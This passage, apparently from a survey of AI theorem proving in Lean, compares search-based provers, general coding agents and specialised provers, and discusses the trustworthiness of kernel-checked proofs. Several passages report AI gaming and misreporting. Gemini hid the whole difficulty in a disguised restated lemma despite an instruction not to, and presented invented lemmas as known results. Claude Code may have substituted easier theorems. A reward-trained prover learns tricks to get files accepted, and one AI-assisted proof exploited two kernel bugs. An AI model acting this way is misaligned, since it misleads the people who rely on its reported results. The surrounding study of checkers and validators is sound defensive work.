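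Reap's lead over the model of equal size is only eight problems, and it may come from how Reap selects library theorems rather than from its search. A second network, with 8 billion parameters, selects these theorems for Reaper-1 at each proof state. When Wang and colleagues replaced this network with each of two rule-based selectors, the score fell to 75.8% and 67.6%, both below Kimina-Prover's. This comparison is a little unfair to Reap, since Reaper-1 was trained to prove theorems using the neural selector's choices.

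A search attempt also involves far more work than writing one proof. Each of Reap's 32 attempts allows up to 8,192 simulations, and the policy suggests six tactics whenever it evaluates a state. Testing all 244 problems took about three hours on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs and 800 processor cores, or about 24 GPU-minutes and 10 core-hours per problem. Wang and colleagues warn that their comparisons are not matched for compute, and they do not report these times for the whole-proof models.

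However, Reap solved 188 problems with a limit of 512 simulations per attempt, and raising the limit 16-fold added only seven more. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising the total from 152 to 195. The training used about 25,000 problems and took 60 GPU-days.

### Fewer decisions with more work in each

Reap records every tactic that Lean runs, so Wang and colleagues could measure how training changed the search. The table compares the model before reinforcement learning, after the fourth stage and after the fifth. The proof and tree sizes are averages over the 151 problems that all three versions solved, and the other rows cover the whole benchmark.

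| Measure | Before | After four stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| States in a successful search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Tactics run by Lean | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Share that Lean accepted | 58% | 61% | 35% |
| Total Lean running time | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

By the end, Lean ran a quarter as many tactics but took 15% longer in total. During the first four stages, the model mainly learned to call solvers or split a problem into cases earlier. In the fifth stage, it began to combine several operations in a single search step. The share of steps that introduced an intermediate result rose from 16% to 35%, and many of these steps also called solvers.

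One of the paper's examples is the theorem that the sum of the cubes of the first n natural numbers equals the square of their sum. After four stages, the model proved it with dozens of steps, many of which repeatedly rearranged the same algebra. After the fifth, it used induction, applied the induction hypothesis, and simplified. The last step of this proof, which the search counts as one decision, split a number into even and odd cases and ran `grind` on both.

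This behaviour arises because Reap counts every search step equally, however much work Lean does inside it, so the model benefits from doing more in each step. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic creates the same incentive. Wang and colleagues suggest that future training could also count running time or tactic length.

BFS-Prover's proofs grew during training, from an average of 10.2 tactics in an early round to 16.7 in a later one. Its training removed easier problems along the way, whereas Reap's figures compare proofs of the same theorems, so the two results do not contradict each other.

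Powerful tactics also weaken the argument from compounding errors. In one competition problem, f(n) is defined as n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and as f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n, and the goal is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with a single call to `simp`, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote over 2,000 lines of calculations. A one-tactic proof has no earlier steps to go wrong. In the group of 151 problems, the median proof from Reap's final model had only two search steps. The calculation predicts little benefit from checking each step in proofs that short, so miniF2F is a poor test of search on long proofs.

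### Why published scores do not settle the question

Published tables often list budgets in different units side by side. Each of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 8,192 attempts is a whole proof. BFS-Prover's budget of 2,048 passes allows up to 2.5 million tactics per problem, Reap's 32 attempts allow about 262,000 simulations, and AlphaProof's budgets are measured in TPU time. BFS-Prover-V2's scores are "accumulative", which means they combine successes from many runs without a fixed limit. Combining runs with different settings raised the original BFS-Prover's score from 70.8% to 73.0%.

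Counting model calls also leaves out the work Lean does. Some systems rebuild the proof state for every branch of a search. *Keep the Proof State Live* (2026) reports that this takes about 60 seconds per branch to load Mathlib and an estimated 18 to 735 seconds to check the proof up to that point. Software that saves the state and copies it for each branch avoids both delays. A search can therefore look inefficient because its software is badly built, even if its choices are good.

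Training compute is even harder to compare. Many provers start from a general model such as Qwen2.5, and their reported figures leave out the compute used to train that model, which Kripner and Straka estimate at around 10^24 operations. They trained NanoProof without such a model and used less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, but it solved only 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts. Using a lot of compute for training may still be worthwhile if each later proof then takes little, so the answer depends partly on how many theorems people want to prove.

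Scores also depend on the versions of the benchmark, as with the corrected miniF2F, and of the software. Vamshi and Yang cite a test in which the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. This 10-point difference is larger than most of the differences between search and sampling.

The strongest systems already solve almost all of miniF2F. PutnamBench leaves more room for improvement, and small search systems do fairly well on it. With 32 attempts, Reap solved 21 problems, compared with 25 for the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and 9 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. However, each of Reap's attempts was a search, while each of the other two models' attempts was one written proof, so again the systems may not have used the same compute.

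## Does a specialised prover still help a strong general model?

AlphaProof, Reap and Goedel-Prover-V2 became good at Lean through long training on formal proofs. The strongest general models now write Lean well without such training. A specialised prover could still be a useful tool. The general model would plan the proof and pass short subgoals to a smaller model that proves them quickly and with little compute. But if the general model can prove those subgoals itself, the extra prover may only complicate the system.

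### Hilbert: a general model with a trained prover

In 2025, researchers had a good reason to combine a general model with a specialised prover. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites a human-graded test in which general models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose. The best open specialised prover had formally proved only 13%.

Hilbert gives the planning to a general model, the reasoner, and the first attempt at each Lean proof to a trained prover:

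1. The prover writes four proofs of the theorem. If one passes, the system stops.
2. Otherwise, the reasoner looks up related theorems in Mathlib, writes a proof in prose and turns it into a proof sketch.
3. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal in the sketch.
4. If a subgoal remains open, the reasoner judges whether it is true and revises the sketch if it is not.
5. If the subgoal seems true, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, using Lean's messages to correct it.
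6. If that also fails, the system splits the subgoal in the same way, up to five levels deep.

The prover goes first because it needs less computation than the reasoner. A proof that passes also settles whether the subgoal is true.

Varambally and colleagues tried several combinations on miniF2F:

| Reasoner | With DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion) | With Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
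| None (prover alone, four attempts) | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.2% |

On their own, the two provers scored 13 points apart. With a Gemini reasoner, the gap shrank to two points or less, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the weaker prover scored higher. The choice of reasoner mattered far more on PutnamBench. With Goedel-Prover-V2, Hilbert solved 88 of 660 problems when the reasoner was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 462 when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

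Hilbert may have needed a specialised prover, though evidently not an especially good one. Varambally and colleagues report no version in which the reasoner works alone. The nearest comparison is Delta Prover, which used only Gemini 2.5 Pro and solved 95.9% of miniF2F with 16,384 calls to the model. Hilbert solved 99.2% with at most 11,300 calls per problem, no more than 4,500 of them to Gemini. The trained prover probably saved some work, although the two systems also split problems differently.

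### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

The most direct test of a specialised prover comes from Google DeepMind, which built AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework with four agents, in all of which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the proofs.

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares a population of sketches |
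|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Agent A is a simple loop in which Gemini edits a Lean file by replacing pieces of text, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. If the file still contains `sorry` at the end of a session, Gemini adds a comment recording any lessons, and a new session starts from that file. Many copies of the loop can run in parallel. They share nothing, and all of them stop once one finds a proof.

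Agent B can also send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Proofs go straight into the sketch, while disproofs and failure messages go into Gemini's prompt.

In agent C, the copies share a growing population of sketches and build on each other's work. To decide which sketches to develop, the agent needs a measure of how promising an unfinished proof is, and Lean does not provide one. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by their clarity, plausibility and novelty. A program turns these rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. From the 64 sketches with the highest ratings, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

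q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the agent has already picked the sketch, and V is the total number of picks for all 64. When V is 100, a new sketch gets a bonus of 2 and a sketch with nine earlier picks gets 0.2. The agent therefore tries every new sketch that makes the top 64.

Agent D combines the population with AlphaProof. AlphaProof runs without test-time learning and usually gets only 400 simulations per goal. The agent stores every result, so if two sketches contain the same subgoal, AlphaProof has to prove it only once.

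### How agent D solved Erdős problem 125

Problem 125 is about numbers that are the sum of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that for all large N they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

Up to N, S₃ has roughly N^0.63 members and S₄ roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to cover every number, so counting does not settle the question. But the sums leave a gap wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of S₃ below 243 is 121, and the largest member of S₄ below 256 is 85, so two such members add up to at most 206. Every other sum is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The agent's proof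 uses close powers like these in an induction that keeps thinning out the set, to show that the lower density is zero.

In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, Gemini answered no to the problem's question and wrote a proof sketch with four subgoals. AlphaProof worked on them for ten minutes and proved three, which were bounds on the two sets and their sums. It failed to prove the fourth, that the lower density is zero, which was nearly the whole problem.

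Gemini labelled this subgoal "too monolithic" and split it. One new lemma was that there are powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as needed, and another was that the sums have a gap near such powers. A third derived the original subgoal. After four more rounds of edits, AlphaProof proved all six goals in under three minutes.

AlphaProof's proofs were useful here, and so was its failure, which led Gemini to look for smaller steps. However, a general model's own failure to prove a step can also show that the step is too large. Agent A later solved the same problem without AlphaProof, though much less often.

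### Nine Erdős problems and 44 integer-sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős statements that the Formal Conjectures collection contained in early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 sessions for each. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the computation spent on the other 344. The nine Lean statements come from seven numbered problems, and two of the nine are variants of the main question. Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970.

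The agent also proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had chosen these conjectures from a larger collection and translated them into Lean.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then read the highest-rated sketches from a sample of the failures. In many, Gemini had put the whole difficulty into one lemma marked `sorry`, which restated the theorem in a slightly different form. Instructing Gemini not to do this did not prevent it. LEAP had the same problem when run without its reviewer. Other Gemini sketches relied on lemmas that Gemini had invented but described as known results.

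A specialised prover is little help with these failures. A disguised copy of the theorem is no easier to prove than the theorem itself, and an invented lemma may be false. AlphaProof can sometimes disprove a false lemma, but Gemini still has to find a better plan.

### All four agents on the solved problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues used agent D for the search because simple loops were still doing poorly on competition benchmarks when they planned it. Afterwards they ran all four agents on the nine problems agent D had solved.

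Agents C and D made 10 attempts at each problem, with ten copies of Gemini working together in each attempt. Agents A and B made 100 attempts at each problem, using one copy per attempt. To compare the agents fairly, Tsoukalas and colleagues put A and B's attempts into groups of up to ten. A group succeeds when any of its attempts finds a proof, and its cost is the total spent on its attempts by then. The table gives the success rates for groups of ten.

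| Erdős problem | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

A strong general model was essential on these nine problems. Agent A solved all of them, while AlphaProof alone solved none, even with about 64 TPU-hours for each. Agent A also solved none when it used either of two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and giving Flash access to AlphaProof made no difference.

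Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. Agents A and B performed similarly on four of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues examine most closely, but B was more efficient than A on 12(ii) and 125.

In total, the table shows agent A succeeding in 79 of 90 groups, B in 80, C in 62 and D in 72. AlphaProof added one success to the independent loops (A to B) and ten to the agents with a shared population (C to D). Five of those ten came from problem 125 and five from problem 138, while the gains and losses on the other problems cancelled out. Sharing sketches lowered the total both with and without AlphaProof, so some of AlphaProof's apparent value in agent D may come from making up for a weakness of the shared population.

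### How far to trust the comparison

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested only problems that agent D had already solved. This choice favours D, which makes agent A's results more impressive. Because A was not tested on the other 344 problems, nobody knows how many of them it would have solved. Luck can also play a large part in a search like this. D solved problem 152 in the original search but in only one of ten later attempts. If D had a similar chance on many other problems, the original search would have missed most of them.

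Ten attempts are also too few to measure modest differences. On problem 125, D succeeded five times out of ten and A once, but a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time if the two agents were equally good. The evidence that D is worse on problem 152 is much stronger. D succeeded once and A eight times, and a gap at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance.

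The plotted costs leave out AlphaProof, which used about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem, excluding the cost of training it. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that including AlphaProof would not change the results beyond the margin of error. That is plausible where a proof costs several hundred dollars, but on problem 741(ii) all the plotted averages are below $25.

The costs also cover only the runs that found a proof. If every run cost $300, an agent that succeeded half the time would spend about $600 per proof, while one that succeeded a tenth of the time would spend about $3,000. Counting failures would therefore strengthen the case for agent D on problem 125 and for agent A on problem 152.

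Moalla and colleagues compared their h1 loop with AlphaProof Nexus on five of the Erdős problems, using the same Gemini model. A single h1 attempt gave a better combination of success rate and cost than agent D. Like agent A, h1 has no trained prover or shared population, but it gives the model better tools. On problem 125, however, every h1 attempt hit a time limit in Lean, so the best evidence in AlphaProof's favour is still this single problem.

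### Newer models without a trained prover

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested newer general models on the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures. Each model ran in a basic loop with a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%, compared with 44 for agent D. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average cost per success was $6 to $10, similar to the $10 the AlphaProof Nexus team estimated for its own agent.

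This comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AlphaProof Nexus team reviewed its 44 results by hand, while Adamczewski did not check whether the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. But over 100 of Adamczewski's 147 results would have to be misformalised to remove the difference, which is unlikely for statements about integer sequences. A better general model evidently helped far more than AlphaProof and the population did.

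AlphaProof itself, using only tree search, solved 50 of the 100 previously solved problems in the *Formal Conjectures* set. Moalla and colleagues also solved 50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated cost limit of less than $0.30 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 78. It also settled 8 of 236 statements listed as open in the collection.

General coding agents have overtaken the trained provers on competition benchmarks too. *Maestro* reports tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with Lean tools but no trained prover or internet access. The table compares some of those results with published scores for systems trained on Lean. The computing budgets differ, and most of the trained systems are older.

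| System | PutnamBench | Lean-IMO-Bench | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion | 93 of 672 | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full workflow | 580 of 660 | – | – |
| Aristotle | – | 29 of 60 | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | – | 34 of 100 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 661 of 672 | 56 of 60 | 70 of 100 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 667 of 672 | 56 of 60 | 73 of 100 |

These agents can still benefit from help, but they may need it more with the mathematics than with the Lean code. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. It solved 4 with only Lean and search tools, and 11 when it could also call an informal prover, in which one copy of Gemini 3 Pro wrote proofs in prose and another checked them. For the last problem, A5, Liu and colleagues added separate agents for subgoals,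 a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of about $1,000.

Stronger models soon needed less of this help. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems by itself in h1 and spent about $82 on A5.

Maestro helps in a different way. Several copies of one model work on different lemmas and report why their attempts fail, and a coordinator uses the reports to revise the whole plan. With Claude Opus 5, this raised the number of theorems proved from 19 to 34, out of 48 taken from recent research papers. Splitting theorems without a coordinator was much less useful. With Claude Fable 5 on FATE-X, that approach solved 76 problems, compared with 77 for Claude Code and 91 for Maestro.

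One FATE-X problem requires a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, and Maestro started with a curve that could not work. The coordinator traced two failed lemmas to this choice and discarded the 22 lemmas that depended on it, although 19 already had proofs. It kept six others, added 11 for a simpler curve and had a complete proof 1.4 hours later. A faster prover could not have completed the original plan, because the curve was wrong.

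### Shorter proofs and better formalisation

Specialised provers still have some advantages. Liu and colleagues compared proofs of problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. On the ten problems that Aristotle solved, its proofs totalled 1,729 lines, while Numina-Lean-Agent's totalled 6,687. Liu and colleagues attribute such short proofs to step-by-step search.

A specialised prover might also make a general agent cheaper. *MerLean-Prover* suggests adding an open Lean model such as Leanstral to its general agent for this reason, but does not test the idea.

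The strongest recent evidence for a specialist comes from *AIProver*, which tests translating research mathematics into Lean. The AIProver system did worse than Claude Code on its own, but Claude Code and Codex can also call it as a tool. The general model then plans, and AIProver writes the Lean code and searches for proofs. The table shows the share of 771 theorems for which at least one of four attempts gave both the correct statement and a complete proof.

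| Added to the coding agent | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 34.1% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% | 44.5% |
| AIProver | 79.8% | 62.4% |

Numina-Lean-Agent, which has no trained Lean prover, accounts for most of the improvement with Claude Code. AIProver scores 7 points higher than Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Code and 18 points higher with Codex, so the specialised prover helps the weaker agent more. AIProver also lowers the cost of an attempt with Claude Code from $2.03 to $1.55, because the expensive model writes less and AIProver runs on local hardware.

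These gains may have little to do with finding proofs. Claude Code alone produced a file that compiled for 92.2% of the theorems, but the file stated the correct theorem for only 41.9%. The share with both a correct statement and a complete proof was also 41.9%, so Claude Code proved nearly every theorem that it stated correctly. Its main weakness was translating the statements. Claude Code may sometimes have replaced a hard theorem with an easier one because it could not prove the original, in which case a better prover would also help.

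## How far a checked proof can be trusted

In the AIProver tests, many of Claude Code's files compiled but did not state the correct theorem. The kernel made no mistake in these cases, because it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, given the definitions and axioms the proof uses.

The kernel's guarantee does not depend on how the proof was found. Every design gives the kernel a proof term, and a lucky guess that passes is as trustworthy as the result of a 95-hour run. The designs differ in the earlier steps, above all in who writes the statement. In AlphaProof's Olympiad test, people wrote the statements and the system could only prove them. A model that works in prose and then formalises its own result may write both the statement and the proof, so nobody else has specified what the proof must establish.

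The logic behind Lean is well supported. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner on type theory of the kind Lean uses. Werner's paper shows how to translate ordinary set theory into this type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in a modest extension of set theory.

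How thoroughly a proof should be checked depends partly on its origin. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit faults or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. They can belong there even if the model has no bad intentions, because a model rewarded in training for every file that Lean accepts may learn any trick that gets a file accepted.

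### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard explained how to test an AI-written Lean proof in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four questions to ask:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Even the second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

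Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when a website applied the questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. The most serious problem was that 13 descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that their pages did not list. The omission was harmless, since the axiom is one of Lean's three standard ones and had appeared only because the new version proves some routine facts differently.

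Buzzard found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's October release. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem.

### When the statement is wrong

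Buzzard gives an example of a misformalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement can be well formed and false. This mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a prover may succeed and the result will look like a breakthrough.

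*Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 misformalisations and sorts them into three levels. In a translation error, the Lean version differs from a clear original. An underspecified problem leaves out something that a formal version needs. In a source error, the original text is not what its author meant. At least 83% of the fixed cases were translation errors.

Two Erdős problems show how much can depend on a word whose meaning is left unspecified. The density of a set of whole numbers describes what share of the numbers up to N belong to it as N grows. If the share approaches a limit, that limit is the natural density. Otherwise, the share keeps moving between a lower density and an upper density. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up about 1/9 of the numbers up to 999 or 9,999, but about 5/9 of those up to 1,999 or 19,999. This set has lower density 1/9, upper density 5/9 and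 no natural density.

Problem 125 asked whether a certain set of sums has positive density, and the first part of problem 741 asked whether a set can be split in a way that preserves positive density. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent first solved versions of both problems that used natural density. In that version of problem 125, a prover could answer no by showing that the set's share of the integers up to n never settles to a limit as n grows, even if the share never fell below one half. The agent also solved the corrected versions, which specify lower density for problem 125 and upper density for problem 741, and the kernel was right to accept the proofs of both the original and the corrected statements.

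Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. The same agent solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's problems for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent could not solve the complex version directly. A numerical calculation suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

### New definitions and test lemmas

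A formal statement is only as reliable as the definitions it uses. People have carefully reviewed Mathlib's definitions, but these do not cover all of mathematics. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

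He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that this statement is correct. If one of the exceptional groups were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too loose. If the list accidentally admitted every group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

One safeguard is to prove small facts about a definition before relying on it. For the 492 integer-sequence conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove test lemmas about the first few terms of each sequence. For example, a sequence that counts the primes up to n begins 0, 1, 2, 2, 3. If the Lean definition counts only the primes below n, it begins 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, and the lemma for the second term cannot be proved. Such tests often catch off-by-one errors, but they cannot detect a definition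 that is wrong only for large n, or a conjecture stated with "some" instead of "all".

The Formal Conjectures collection includes 2,144 test statements. Its maintainers also have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the problems, and most of the apparent solutions reveal misformalisations. For instance, a quick disproof of an easy special case suggests that a definition is wrong.

### Axioms, gaps and altered files

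Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. This list exposed the false successes in Vamshi and Yang's tests, and it shows any invented axioms as well as any remaining `sorry`. It is less reliable if untrusted code runs in the same session, because that code might interfere with the result.

The check marks in Lean's editor are even weaker evidence. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a nonsensical proof that the editor marked as correct. The bug was in a basic text-handling function outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

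An agent that can edit the whole file might also change the theorem, deliberately or not. AlphaProof Nexus therefore marks the parts of the file that Gemini may edit, and a validator rejects unsafe changes to the statement. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for possibly malicious proofs, takes a trusted file with the original statement and a second file with the proposed proof. It confirms that the statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then has the kernel check the proof separately. SafeVerify makes a similar comparison between compiled files. Neither tool can detect an error in the trusted statement, so someone other than the prover should write or review it.

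### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

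Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the fault arose because the kernel skipped a check on part of certain type definitions. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the faulty input, but a program could bypass the front end by sending a definition directly to the kernel. The fault was a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

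Two of the usual safeguards also failed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator. The independent checker nanoda also accepted the file. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the week-old version used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

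People soon found other bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug did not affect comparator. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which Nanoda caught.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questions whether a second, independent checker is worth using. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He argues that storing complete proof terms for later checking is unnecessary, and that systems built around them put too much into the kernel. Isabelle instead relies on its programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create theorems.

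Paulson's objection was weakened two days after he wrote it, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught the other bugs. However, these were bugs that researchers had gone looking for, not false theorems that someone had published. De Moura replies that with a second kernel, an attacker still has to find two different faults, provided that users keep both programs up to date. The checkers must also be independent. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

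### Kernels with their own proofs

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which has a formal proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so programming mistakes like the one in July should no longer make it accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

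Relying on the consistency proof is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and it does not cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's.

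Size is now a more practical problem. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent Lean project has over 50 million, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not work at that scale. As a result, the largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to check again with a different kernel.

Some researchers still expect a flawed proof to pass the checks. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, announces a bet that within a year an AI-written proof will pass comparator and attract the attention of experienced Lean users, who will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a fault in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

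### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

A Lean proof may establish a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has tried to publish an article written strictly this way. A model translating an ordinary proof into Lean therefore has to fill many gaps, and it may replace a faulty step with one that works.

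OpenAI produced a prose proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs do not correspond. The theorem is not in doubt, since OpenAI's formal statement is the one already in the Formal Conjectures collection, with only technical changes. But a reader who wants to reuse a lemma from the prose proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

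Bastounis and his coauthors also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not measure how often translations of real papers go wrong.

### How often readers of prose are wrong

If nobody formalises a proof, a model or a person has to judge it. The table lists three recent tests that compared model graders with human experts. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published figures.

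| Test | Proofs | Wrong proofs that passed | Passed proofs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*: GPT-5.2 Pro | University-level | 38% | about 17% |
| Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*: three models that must all agree | Olympiad | about 7% | 14.5% |
| *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026): eight readings by one model, none finding an error | Textbook | about 7% | 8.7% |

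GPT-5.2 Pro was the best of the seven graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the wrong proofs. Grayzel's graders did much better, but they could compare each proof with a correct solution, which nobody has for an open problem. Many of their mistakes were also on borderline proofs. In 32 of the 45 cases where they passed a proof that experts had failed, the experts had given it four or five points out of seven.

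Asking the same model to read a proof several times helps, but errors remain. In the textbook test, human annotators found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight readings. When one of the eight readings had found an error, the rate was 30%.

A model may also grade proofs too leniently when their reasoning resembles its own. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a grader based on OpenAI's o3. ProofGrader misgraded 28.9% of the proofs written by o3, a higher share than for the other models' proofs, and it sometimes treated a fatal gap as a missing detail.

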